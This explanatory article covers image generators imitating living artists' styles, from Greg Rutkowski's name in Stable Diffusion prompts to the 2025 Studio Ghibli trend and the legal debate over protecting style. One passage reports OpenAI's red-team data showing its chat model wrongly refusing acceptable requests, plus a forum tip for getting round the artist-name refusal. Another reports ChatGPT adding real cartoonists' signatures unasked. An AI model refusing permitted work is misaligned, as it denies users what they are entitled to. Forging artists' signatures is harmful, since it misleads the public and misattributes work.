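# Imitation of living artists' styles by image generators, from Greg Rutkowski to Studio Ghibli

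## How Greg Rutkowski's name became a prompt, and why artists objected

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes, full of dragons and wizards, in a classical style for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. In 2022 his name became one of the most popular terms in prompts, the text users write to tell an image generator what picture to make. People included his name because it produced new pictures that looked much like his. This is style imitation, which means making a new picture in the recognisable manner of an artist or studio without copying a particular work. The public dispute over it started largely with Rutkowski and reached a mass audience in March 2025, when ChatGPT users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio.

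Stable Diffusion made Rutkowski suddenly famous. The London company Stability AI released the program in late August 2022, and anyone could download it for free and use it commercially. Within a month, MIT Technology Review had published an article about him, *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). In *It's terrifying*, a Creative Bloq interview from the following year, Rutkowski said he spends 20 to 40 hours on an illustration. Stable Diffusion users could put his name in a prompt and generate an image in about five seconds.

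### How a name steers the picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The link between Rutkowski's name and a visual style comes from training on captioned pictures, not from looking up his paintings. That training happened in two separate parts of the program.

One part is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web images with their descriptions, according to *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano et al., 2024). CLIP converts both texts and images into lists of numbers, and training adjusts it so that a caption's numbers are close to those of its own picture and far from those of other pictures. If a name often appears in captions for painterly pictures of dragons, its numbers end up close to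 those of such pictures.

The other part is the network that removes the noise. Its training pictures came from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets of links to captioned web images. Noveck and O'Brien (2023), in *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’*, describe the collection as an index of links that stores no images. In training, the developers compress each captioned picture from 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with four numbers in each cell. They add a known amount of noise, and the network tries to predict that noise from the noisy grid and the encoded caption. The network is then adjusted slightly to reduce its error. If the pictures with Rutkowski's name in the caption share a palette and a kind of brushwork, using the name helps the network predict the noise, so it learns to associate his name with those features.

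A user's prompt then goes through the same machinery. Version 1 cuts a prompt off after 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its encoder works with vectors of 768 numbers, as Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *DiffusionDB*, report. The vectors enter the noise-removing network through cross-attention, a mechanism that the model card on Microsoft Azure also lists for a later version: each patch of the unfinished picture draws on each vector in proportion to how well the two match. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program combines the two predictions:

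noise to remove = e(empty) + s × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

The user sets s, the guidance scale. Wang and colleagues print two sample records, one with a scale of 7 over 50 steps and the other with a scale of 11 over 100. So at each step, the program multiplies any difference a name makes to the prediction several times over.

MIT Technology Review tried a prompt that included Rutkowski's name and described a wizard with a sword and a glowing orb fighting a fierce dragon. Without an artist's name, such a prompt specifies the subject but not the style, so the picture drifts towards whatever style is common among captioned images of wizards and dragons. It might look like a cartoon or a screenshot from a game. If a user then adds "by Greg Rutkowski" at the end and keeps the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise, the subject mostly stays the same but the style changes. CLIP processes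 text from left to right, so the vectors for the wizard and the dragon don't change, and the name adds a few new ones. In the early steps, when the image is mostly noise, the new vectors shift the large areas of light and colour and may also change the composition. In the late steps, they affect the texture of the paint. One of the magazine's wizards had hair but no head, but it judged its results "not a million miles away" from Rutkowski's style.

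Rutkowski describes the process similarly. Stew (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying that it was more like "following some movements similar to my works", and that the program had not "copied bits of my work and just pasted it".

### What the counts measure

By the best-known count, Rutkowski's name had been used in prompts about 93,000 times by mid-September 2022. MIT Technology Review took the figure from Lexica, a website that then tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts. Picasso, Leonardo and Michelangelo each appeared in around 2,000 prompts or fewer. For comparison, The Hustle's *AI can't get enough of this fantasy artist* reports that a Lexica search for "cat" returned 16,800 images.

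This is a count of text matches on one site. It is a poor guide to how many people were involved, since one user may run nearly the same prompt fifty times, and it doesn't measure how closely the pictures resembled his.

In a better-documented count, Wang and colleagues collected 1.8 million unique prompts from Stable Diffusion's public server on Discord, a chat platform, and also found "greg rutkowski" among the common phrases. McCormack and colleagues later analysed most of those prompts. Of the prompts that named a person, 9.58% named Rutkowski, compared with 1.43% for the runner-up, the American illustrator James Jean. The prompts date from Stable Diffusion's public beta test in August 2022, so he already led before most people could use the program. But he was not in the top ten in either of their samples from Midjourney, a rival generator, one from mid-2022 and one from late 2023. MIT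 Technology Review did find his name thousands of times on Midjourney's server, but naming him so often seems to have been a habit of Stable Diffusion's users in particular.

The larger totals are less reliable. In 2023 Rutkowski told the BBC that people had used his name more than 400,000 times since September 2022, a figure that BBC's *AI* repeats without explaining how it was counted. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (Ortiz, 2023) also gives about 400,000, but as a total for December 2022 across Midjourney, Stability AI and a pornography generator, Unstable Diffusion. Stew gave 300,000 in February 2023. A running total cannot fall, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they count different things. It is safe to say only that the total was in the hundreds of thousands.

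### Why this name

MIT Technology Review offered several reasons. His pictures look impressive, he is prolific, and much of his work is online in high quality. Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator, came with his name in an example prompt. He also wrote English alt text for his uploads, which describes images for people who use screen readers and gives anyone who scrapes the web a ready-made caption. The language may have mattered a good deal because, according to Wang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B(en), which consists mainly of images with English descriptions. Rutkowski is Polish, and pictures described in Polish would mostly have been left out.

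Nobody seems to have tested these reasons against one another. Good captions help to explain why the name had an effect, but not why so many people typed it, since plenty of other painters have large, well-described portfolios. Its popularity more likely came from users copying one another. Wang and colleagues repeat a comparison of users to wizards who add a phrase to their "spell book" without understanding why it works. Early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended phrases such as "trending on artstation", after the portfolio site ArtStation, where Rutkowski shows his work, and for a while such phrases did improve the pictures.

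His name became a phrase of this kind. One prompt in a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, asks for a crowd listening to its new king, then adds "fantasy, medieval, highly detailed, Artstation" and "painting by greg rutkowski". It is unclear whether the person who wrote it wanted Rutkowski's style or just a good picture. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), a study of 72,980 prompts, lists him as a keyword alongside Studio Ghibli and the architect Zaha Hadid. Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that some services even made him a default, so that users could just click "Greg". He said his popularity was "still a mystery" to him.

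### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the way back

In late November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Rutkowski's name largely stopped working as a prompt. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes a user who asked on Discord, "What did you do to greg".

Accounts conflict on why Stable Diffusion 2.0 was worse at imitating artists' styles. Many users assumed that the company had deleted artists' pictures from the training data. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the pictures stayed in, but the names of modern artists were removed from the labels. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here" and confirmed that their images were still in the data. He attributed the change to the text encoder. Version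 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, is consistent with his explanation. It presents the new encoder and mentions a filter for adult content, but none for artists.

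The pictures stayed and the encoder changed, but that is probably not quite the whole explanation. Version 2.1 followed in December with the same type of encoder and handled art styles much better, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company credited more training and a looser adult-content filter. The earlier filter had removed many harmless pictures of people, and it may have removed some art too.

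Much of the name's effect in version 1 presumably came from OpenAI's encoder, since both versions were trained on LAION's captions but only version 1 used that encoder. OpenAI never published the encoder's training data.

It is unclear whether Stability AI wanted this result. Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked if the changes were meant to reduce legal risk, though Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume they were. Mostaque told users who missed the artists that they could "fine-tune" them back in.

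Users already knew how to fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of images, so an artist's name could work as a prompt even if the artist was not famous or well represented in LAION. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) describes the case of Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator who learned from an email that an AI model had been trained on her work. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, had used 32 of her illustrations to train Stable Diffusion to connect them with the phrase "holliemengert artstyle". He used DreamBooth, a method from Google that can add a new subject or style with as few as three to five images. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

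A LoRA, a small add-on file that users can share, makes this lighter still. People usually make one because a general-purpose model falls short on a particular genre or look, according to CTPwiki's *LoRA*. A LoRA is lighter because it leaves the original model unchanged. Suppose one layer of the network is a table of 768 by 768 numbers, or 589,824 in all. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every one of them. A LoRA freezes the table and trains two thinner ones, say 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, whose product the program adds to the original. That leaves 12,288 numbers to train, about 2% as many.

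In 2023 a developer who goes by Lykon made a Rutkowski LoRA and posted it on Civitai, a site where users exchange such files. Lykon wrote there that Rutkowski's name had been among the most used in the older version of the image generator but was now "mostly gone". Harrison Dupré quotes the note in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*: "This isn't perfect but it's close enough." Rutkowski had by then been objecting in public for most of a year. Lykon offered to take the file down if he asked, but removing it from Civitai would not have stopped anyone from training another.

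### What the artists objected to

Rutkowski did not mind at first. He told MIT Technology Review that he had thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to check whether a client had published a piece, and found pictures under his name that he had not made. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he said. He expected to lose track of his own work among the imitations, and he told the BBC that people just discovering him would be confused. According to Creative Bloq, some users signed their generated pictures as Rutkowski and fooled real fans. He did not blame people for typing his name, which he called "a cool experiment" for them.

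In Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It*, Rutkowski objected that companies' image generators used artists' names as a guide to style without asking anyone's permission. Artnet News quoted his proposed remedy in its headline, *'A.I. Should Exclude Living Artists From Its Database,' Says One Painter* (2022).

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist in San Francisco who has worked on Marvel films, focused on permission when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. She first encountered the technology in April 2022, before Stable Diffusion was public, when she found a website of generated "studies" under the names of artists, some of them her friends. None of them had known about it, and the site's owners did not reply to requests for removal. She later found almost all of her fine art in LAION. Ortiz told the senators that the companies had used artists'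 work "without consent, credit, or compensation". She also pointed out that when Stability AI announced a music generator in September 2022, it warned that training on copyrighted data could lead to legal trouble, yet it had trained its image generator on copyrighted pictures.

The Dutch illustrator Lois van Baarle ranked third among the artists McCormack and colleagues counted in Stable Diffusion prompts. During the mass protest by artists against AI images on ArtStation in December 2022, she raised the same point, asking why visual artists were treated differently.

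Mengert objected most to the use of her name. She could not have agreed to Kalu's use of her pictures even if he had asked, because clients such as Disney owned some of them. She also thought the model imitated her work poorly. It picked up brush textures and colours, which she regards as the surface of her work, but missed the expressions and the appealing characters. If the tool had been presented as a generic "stylized image creator", she would have felt some distance from what people made with it. She told Baio that having her name attached to it felt "very uncomfortable and invasive". So her objection does not depend on the imitation being accurate, and a poor one under her name may even be worse. Researchers have since tried to measure how accurate such imitations are. Kalu thought his model was legal and the technology inevitable, but admitted that it "directly uses the work of the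 artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model. Two days later he released another, trained on the work of the comic artist James Daly III.

Kelly McKernan, a painter in Nashville who uses the pronoun they, had the same experience on a larger scale. A website had recommended McKernan's name as a prompt term for art in the style of "The Lord of the Rings", according to RealClearBooks' *Is A.I. Art Stealing from Artists?* (2023), and users put it into more than 12,000 public Midjourney prompts. McKernan told KCRW, a California radio station, that more than 50 of their works were in the scraped data. They wrote to some of the companies and heard "crickets". They wanted a system in which artists opt in, because artists cannot opt out of a dataset if they do not know they are in it.

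McKernan also gives the most specific account of lost work. They used to get several commissions a month, for self-published novels and for albums by local musicians, and told TIME that these were drying up. The explanation offered is that a client who wants a book cover can put the artist's name in a prompt and get something "close enough and good enough" for a fraction of the price. This is plausible, even if the imitation fools no one, but the TIME article identifies no client who had done it. In Creative Bloq's *Illustrator Kelly McKernan reveals the raw impact of AI on artists' lives*, McKernan said their income had dropped significantly, but they could not be certain how much of the drop was due to AI. Ortiz had worked on three productions that used generated images and knew colleagues who had lost jobs. Neither had figures for the trade as a whole, and not every artist on the lists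 of popular names felt threatened. Peter Mohrbacher, fourth on the list for Stable Diffusion prompts, has talked of using Midjourney as a personalised generator for his own work.

In January 2023, McKernan, Ortiz and the artist Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the online gallery DeviantArt. Rutkowski later joined the case.

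## The Studio Ghibli images of March 2025 and the rules on living artists

The artists' lawsuit was still pending on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator as part of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days, social media was full of selfies, family photos and memes redrawn in what the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes as Studio Ghibli's soft pastel palette. For *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) spoke to Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur living near Aachen, Germany, who had asked ChatGPT to convert a photo of Mali, his three-year-old ragdoll cat, to the Ghibli style. The result looked like both Mali and a cat from "Kiki's Delivery Service", and he was thinking of hanging it on the wall. Other people converted "Disaster Girl", a meme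 of a four-year-old smiling slightly while a house burns behind her.

OpenAI encouraged the trend for Ghibli-style images. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture on X to a Ghibli-style portrait, and the trend picked up after he demonstrated the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. Rutkowski's name, by contrast, had spread mostly because users copied one another's prompts.

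The scale was also different. Fortune (2025), citing Altman's figures, reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour on the Monday after the launch; its first million had taken five days. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week. That total, five or six per user, includes images of every kind, and OpenAI did not say how many were in the Ghibli style. If one in a hundred were, that would be seven million images, about 75 times the 93,000 prompts in the best-known count for Rutkowski. By September 2026 the weekly total had grown to more than 3 billion images, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), though this includes images that other companies' software makes with OpenAI's models.

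### What had changed since 2022

In 2022, Stable Diffusion users usually asked for a style by typing a subject followed by a string of style terms, and getting a good picture took practice. By 2025, users could upload a photo and ask for a different style in an ordinary sentence, as *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025) explains. Stable Diffusion could also start from a photo, but it added noise to the photo and then removed the noise guided by the prompt, so the style barely changed if it added a little noise and the likeness disappeared if it added a lot.

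OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT itself; it is not a diffusion model. (A system card is a company's account of a model's risks and safeguards.) An autoregressive model produces its output in order, predicting each piece from everything before it, which here includes the conversation and the uploaded photo. So for Lingeswaran's picture, the model could take Mali's face and pose from the photo, and the outlines and colours from what it had learned about Ghibli films in training.

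The words "Studio Ghibli" therefore had much the same effect as Rutkowski's name. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had trained the model on "publicly available data" and on data from partners such as Shutterstock, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*. OpenAI did not reply when O'Brien and Parvini asked whether it had a licence to train on the studio's work.

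### OpenAI's line between artists and studios

OpenAI already had a rule on styles when the trend began. In the addendum, published on the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that an artist's name in a prompt could produce images resembling that artist's work, and that this worried the creative community. It had chosen a "conservative approach" and set the generator to refuse prompts that ask for the style of a living artist. Jackson presented the rule as the end of the Ghibli trend, but also noted that the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's previous image generator, had contained the same rule. OpenAI soon clarified that it allowed "broader studio styles", and praised the "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations" that people had made with them.

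The Decoder first reported that ChatGPT had stopped making Ghibli-style images, then found in its own tests that some requests triggered a copyright warning while others went through. It suggested that the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI's test results make this plausible. The system has three layers of safeguards: the chat model can decline a request, classifiers can block the prompt after the chat model has passed it on, and a separate model can block the finished picture. On prompts from red teamers, who try to get round a system's safeguards, the second and third layers alone wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that figure to 14.4%, but raised the share of tests without a forbidden image only from 95.5% to 97.1%. So the chat model was easily the most overcautious layer,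 at least on difficult prompts. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1% with or without the chat model's refusals. OpenAI gave no separate results for artists' styles.

There is less evidence on how the rule worked for individuals. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone complained of constant refusals. Someone replied that the words "in the style of Alex Webb" were to blame, since Webb is a living photographer, and recommended describing the look with adjectives and photography terms instead. A forum reply is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal, but if the rule does depend on the name, describing the look is an easy way round it. OpenAI did not say in the addendum whether it also refuses when a user uploads one of an artist's pictures and asks for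 another like it.

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Getting Animated* defends allowing studio styles as a way to give users "as much creative freedom as possible". A better argument is that the harms artists complained of in 2022, lost commissions and imitations circulating with their names attached, fall on people who work under their own names. A studio's look is the work of many people over decades, and a generated picture of somebody's cat does not compete with a feature film. A rule about names is also fairly easy to apply. If OpenAI banned the look itself, it would have to decide where Ghibli's style stops and ordinary anime begins.

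But Ghibli is an awkward case for this argument because, as Futurism points out, Hayao Miyazaki, who pioneered what people think of as the Ghibli look and directed most of the studio's best-known films, is still alive. Taken literally, the rule means ChatGPT should refuse "in the style of Hayao Miyazaki" and accept "in the style of Studio Ghibli", although most users would expect much the same picture from both. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's policies prevent images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". This is hard to reconcile with the Ghibli pictures unless work released under a studio's name no longer counts as an artist's.

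The rule also covers an illustrator who sells under her own name but not an animator who has spent a career drawing for a studio, even if the generator threatens both of their jobs. The distinction made no difference to Karla Ortiz, a plaintiff against Stability AI and Midjourney, who told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote its products. The distinction makes more sense for a studio whose style many artists have shaped than for one as closely tied to a single living director as Ghibli.

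It is unclear whether OpenAI still applies the rule. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, mentions artists' styles. The newer model's safety tests cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and several other categories, but not imitation. These omissions don't prove that OpenAI dropped the rule, since each card concentrates on new risks and describes safeguards built on those of the previous version.

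Users whom ChatGPT refused could try other image generators. The European Commission's *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025) names Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, as another source of the Ghibli-style pictures. Midjourney had accepted thousands of prompts with Rutkowski's or McKernan's name in 2022. According to Jackson, Google had added a similar image feature to Gemini 2.0 Flash about a week before OpenAI did, and the early trouble with it was over users removing watermarks from copyrighted pictures.

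### What the studio's people have said

As the pictures spread, people also shared Miyazaki's 2016 remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself". He made it in a documentary by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, and he was not talking about imitations of his films. O'Brien and Parvini write that he had just watched a computer-animated body writhe and drag itself along by its head. The presenter told him that AI could generate grotesque movements beyond human imagination, which might be useful for zombies. Miyazaki replied that he had a friend with a disability whose muscles are so stiff that he struggles to do a high five. Thinking of this friend, he could not find the animation interesting, and he said that whoever made it "has no idea what pain is".

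So Miyazaki was objecting mainly to people who treated a suffering body as a curiosity. He also said that he would never want to use "this technology" in his work. That makes it fair to call him hostile to AI animation as he saw it then, but it is a stretch to quote him as a critic of the 2025 pictures. According to Toshio Suzuki, Ghibli's chairman and producer, Miyazaki doesn't know what generative AI is.

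Suzuki said this in a September 2026 interview with the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend* (Zotomayor, 2026) summarises the interview. At the height of the trend, he turned down many interview requests because he thought it was a fad that would soon bore people. He said that anyone with a little knowledge could see through the imitations and that they were "not interesting either". He criticised their quality but did not say that they had harmed the studio.

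A month earlier Miyazaki's son Goro, who also directs films for the studio, had sounded just as relaxed. "We didn't think much of it, to be honest," he told Bloomberg, according to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*, but he said it would be a problem if someone started making a lot of money from it. He may have meant the people who make the pictures, few of whom seem to have earned anything. If he meant OpenAI, the problem may already exist, because the company gained a huge number of users in the weeks when its chief executive was promoting the style.

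Studio Ghibli belongs to the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese anti-piracy group that wrote to OpenAI in October 2025 and asked it to stop training its video model, Sora 2, on members' works without permission. The letter doesn't contradict what Suzuki and Goro Miyazaki said, since they were talking about fans' pictures rather than a company's use of the films themselves.

### The signed New Yorker cartoons

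In October 2026 a case came to light in which ChatGPT signed a cartoon with the name of an artist the user had not mentioned. After the country singer Dolly Parton died in August, a fan asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook. It showed Parton entering heaven arm in arm with the actor Tim Curry, who had died the same month, and carried the signature "BLOPER", which the New Yorker cartoonist Brendan Loper uses. Tens of thousands of people liked, shared or commented on it, and strangers wrote to Loper to ask if it was his. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) recounts the story from an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism.

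Deck found more than 15 New Yorker cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT had reproduced. He collected some examples from online forums and generated others in his own tests, including the signatures of living cartoonists such as Liza Donnelly and dead ones such as Saul Steinberg. Signatures matter to cartoonists because blogs and social media often show their work without its original context, and the signature may be all that connects a drawing to its creator. "The signature for me is the certificate of authenticity," Loper said in a passage that The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) reprints.

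OpenAI would not explain how its models had picked up the signatures. Most likely, the training data included many signed New Yorker cartoons, and the model learned to reproduce a name in the corner as part of what such a cartoon looks like. OpenAI need not have taken the cartoons from the magazine, because copies are all over the web. The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson told Deck that it had never allowed any developer to train on the cartoons.

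The request for the Parton cartoon named a magazine, so OpenAI's rule allowed it if a magazine's style counts as a broader style, like a studio's. But the New Yorker's style is made up of individual cartoonists' styles, and the picture had one living cartoonist's name on it. In 2022 users typed Rutkowski's name into their prompts, whereas now the generator was adding cartoonists' names unasked. A refusal that depends on the words of the prompt cannot prevent that.

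Jason Adam Katzenstein, another of the cartoonists, was less worried about confusion than about losing work. In The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker*, he calls the results "an uncanny simulacrum of an impression of a joke". He thinks their purpose, whether or not they are funny, is to make cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time".

After Deck contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to answer requests for New Yorker-style cartoons with a warning about "similarity to third-party content". When Nieman Lab published the investigation, the chatbot was still putting real New Yorker cartoonists' names on some of its generic cartoons, according to TechSpot.

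## Three views on whether style should be protected

US law gives the New Yorker cartoonists some protection for their signatures and for each cartoon, but not for their drawing style. Some artists' groups want the law to protect style too. Technology companies, film studios and civil-liberties groups mostly want style to stay free for anyone to use. Others would protect an artist's name and livelihood without letting anyone own a style.

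### What copyright covers now

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from copyright, even when a protected work contains it. Under this rule, which lawyers call the idea/expression distinction, copyright covers the particular form of a work but not the ideas, methods or manner behind it. Courts have usually treated style as an idea. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a 2023 ruling from a federal court in California that style is an idea "no matter how creative". In *Elements of Style* (2024), the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel cites a 2020 case in which a Michigan court rejected a man's claim to own the copyright in "the anime art style".

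Suppose Rutkowski paints a red dragon coiled around a ruined tower. Someone who uses his palette and brushwork to generate a different dragon in a different scene has taken only his style, but generating the same dragon on the same tower from the same angle may infringe his copyright, even if the program made the whole image from scratch. A request for a picture "in the style of" an artist can therefore lead to infringement if the result reproduces protectable parts of a particular work. The Copyright Office says that training a system on an artist's own works so that it can imitate them may also support a claim in some situations.

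Japan, where Studio Ghibli is based, takes much the same position. Its Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance in 2024 that treats style as an idea, which anyone may use. A generated picture infringes only if it resembles the creative expression in an existing work and derives from that work. Japanese law also lets developers copy works for data analysis without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. According to the guidance, however, a small group of works by one creator may share creative expression as well as a style, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on them to reproduce that expression may fall outside the exception.

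### The case for protecting style

The Copyright Office asked for public comments on AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. Many commenters wanted protection against imitations of style, arguing mainly that generators can produce far more of them than people can. The law could safely leave style unprotected when a human imitator had to spend years learning a style and then paint every picture by hand. Rutkowski takes 20 to 40 hours over an illustration. A rival of equal skill would need about as long, and so could at most double the supply of such pictures. In that time, one Stable Diffusion user generating an image every five seconds could make between 14,400 and 28,800.

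The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, warned that copying a signature style "en masse" might undermine the market value of an artist's own work. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said authors who had spent years developing a voice were now finding imitations of it on sale. Someone had already used AI to write the last two novels of George R.R. Martin's unfinished series. In 2024, Karla Ortiz complained to a House subcommittee about instant "facsimiles" of work that had taken artists a lifetime to learn.

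An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023, the top Google result for Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's style. Someone looking for McKernan's paintings would have come to the imitation first. This is only one search on one day, but it shows a harm that a human imitator could hardly have caused.

Style would be difficult to protect because a court would have to define it. Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes in a classical manner, but other artists painted dragons and used dramatic light before him. If he owned the combination, later fantasy painters would probably struggle to tell whether they had copied it.

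The best reply is Sobel's argument that courts already make judgements of this kind. He defines style as a "constellation of expressive choices" in a work or a group of works. Copyright can protect the combination even if it protects none of the choices alone. When judges decide whether one picture infringes another, they ask whether the two are substantially similar, both in their separate parts and in their overall look. Courts also regularly find protectable expression in several works taken together. Sobel's example is the model that Ogbogu Kalu trained on 32 of Hollie Mengert's illustrations. Its pictures are composed differently from hers but share an overall look, and he thinks an even-handed court might find infringement. He concludes that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time".

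This helps the case for protecting style, though less than it might seem to. Sobel says that he is describing the law, not recommending it, and that there are powerful arguments for narrowing copyright. He also describes the similarity test as notoriously erratic. Judges have to break a picture down into its elements, which they say they cannot do, while also judging its appeal as a whole. Neither an artist who relied on that test nor one accused under it could be confident of winning.

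Ownership is also a problem. Mengert's clients, including Disney, own some of the pictures that Kalu used. If the copyright in those pictures protected her style, part of the right to that style would presumably belong to the clients.

### The case for leaving style free

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Copyright Office that a style that can be identified only across several works is "far too abstract" to protect. She found it hard to see how protecting even the stylistic features of a single work could be reconciled with section 102(b). Her objection is partly practical. A court can compare one painting with another, but a style has no fixed boundaries, so an artist who sues over one has to describe it for the lawsuit, probably in whatever way best fits the defendant's picture.

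The other argument is that protecting style would harm everyone else who makes pictures. Artists learn by imitation, and most styles draw largely on earlier ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that restricting something as "elusive" as style would undermine the cultural progress that copyright is meant to serve. Google said a law against imitating style would impoverish "the cultural commons from which all artists can freely take inspiration".

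Google sells an image generator, so its position is unsurprising. The Motion Picture Association represents the big film studios, which own some of the most recognisable styles in the world and might gain a good deal from a right to control them, though they also borrow styles. It still told the Copyright Office that the law grants no exclusive rights over artistic style, and that this follows from one of copyright's most basic principles.

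Ordinary copyright does not distinguish between copying by hand and copying by machine. If Congress added style to the list of things copyright protects, an art student who taught herself to paint like Rutkowski would infringe whenever she sold a picture in his style. This is a serious objection to a general right in style, but it does not address the complaint about quantity, because nobody who wrote to the Copyright Office about AI was asking for protection against art students who imitate them.

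Congress could apply the right only to pictures made with AI. That would exempt the student who works by hand, but many illustrators now use AI for part of a picture, and a court would still have to decide whose style it was. The practical part of Samuelson's objection would therefore remain, though the worry about human artists would be much weaker.

### Protecting the name and the trade

Samuelson thinks artists have some grounds for complaint. She told the Copyright Office that prompts naming living artists can leave an artist's name publicly attached to works the artist never made, and that these can far outnumber the artist's real works. She thought trademark law and the right of publicity could deal with this more easily than copyright.

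The right of publicity, a matter of state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute, for example, covers a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness". The federal Lanham Act, which governs trademarks and unfair competition, allows a claim for false endorsement when a seller's use of a name misleads buyers into thinking that the named person approves the product. To apply these laws, a court must decide whether someone has traded on a person's identity or misled the public about it. Courts have long decided such questions, and doing so doesn't require them to define a style.

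SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, argued that such laws might apply whenever an AI program uses an artist's name as a prompt. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, said that mimicking a creator's writing style may be an unfair or deceptive practice, especially if it deceives consumers or exploits the creator's reputation. But the commission was describing cases that also involve a "copyright violation", so it is unclear how much this would help an artist whose copyright nobody had infringed.

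A few courts have gone further and treated a manner of performing as part of a person's identity. A federal appeals court in California accepted an athlete's style of play as an element of likeness in 2013, and a Texas court did the same for performing style in 1999. A federal court in New York refused to do so in 2008 because it read that state's statute strictly. All of these cases are about how a person moves or performs, and treating brushwork as part of a painter's identity would be a further step.

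Much of the harm involves no deception, which is the weakness of this approach. In McKernan's account of lost commissions, the clients know they are not getting McKernan's own work, and they don't have to show the artist's name to anyone.

The U.S. Copyright Office nevertheless took a similar position in July 2024. It called the artists' concerns serious and said appropriate remedies should be available. It recommended a new federal law against digital replicas, which are realistic fakes of a person's voice or appearance, but advised Congress not to include style in it "at this time". It said existing laws may already be effective against unfair or deceptive copying of style, and that there are policy reasons not to turn style into something like property. It also said it might revisit this conclusion if existing protections proved inadequate. Its advice therefore depends partly on whether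 artists can win under those laws, which the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI and Midjourney has begun to test.

### Adobe's proposal and what Congress has done

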